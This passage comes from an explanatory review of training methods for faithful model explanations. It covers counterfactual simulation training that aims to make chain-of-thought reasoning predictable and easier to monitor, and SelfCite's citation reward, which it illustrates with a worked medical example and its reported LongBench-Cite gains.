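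Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the model's reasoning instead of a final statement. Their training signal is whether a reader of the reasoning can predict how the model would answer an altered question. In a comparison of methods, Zhou and colleagues note that Hase and Potts use several kinds of information and test transfer between them, but don't train or test what the final answer discloses. The training aims to make reasoning easier to monitor, which is useful to a developer who can read it. Users who can't read it may not benefit, because CREDIT's results suggest that the improvement may not carry over to the answer.

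*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these methods to relevance labels for long documents, because it trains a model to cite individual sentences. For a statement R, a document C and cited sentences E, the reward is

reward = log p(R | E alone) − log p(R | C without E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the document is not. In the woman's case, the probability of "kidney" is about 0.80 with the old blood count alone and 0.20 without it, so citing that sentence gives a reward of log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. Citing the symptoms and the lack of fever, as a doctor would, gives about −1.6. Citing all four sentences gives about 0.8, which in this case is less than citing the blood count alone.

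Chuang and colleagues used the reward both to pick the best of several candidate citations and to fine-tune the model. Citation F1 rose by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a test with long documents. But that test scores whether the cited sentences support the statement, whereas the reward measures their influence on the model's output.
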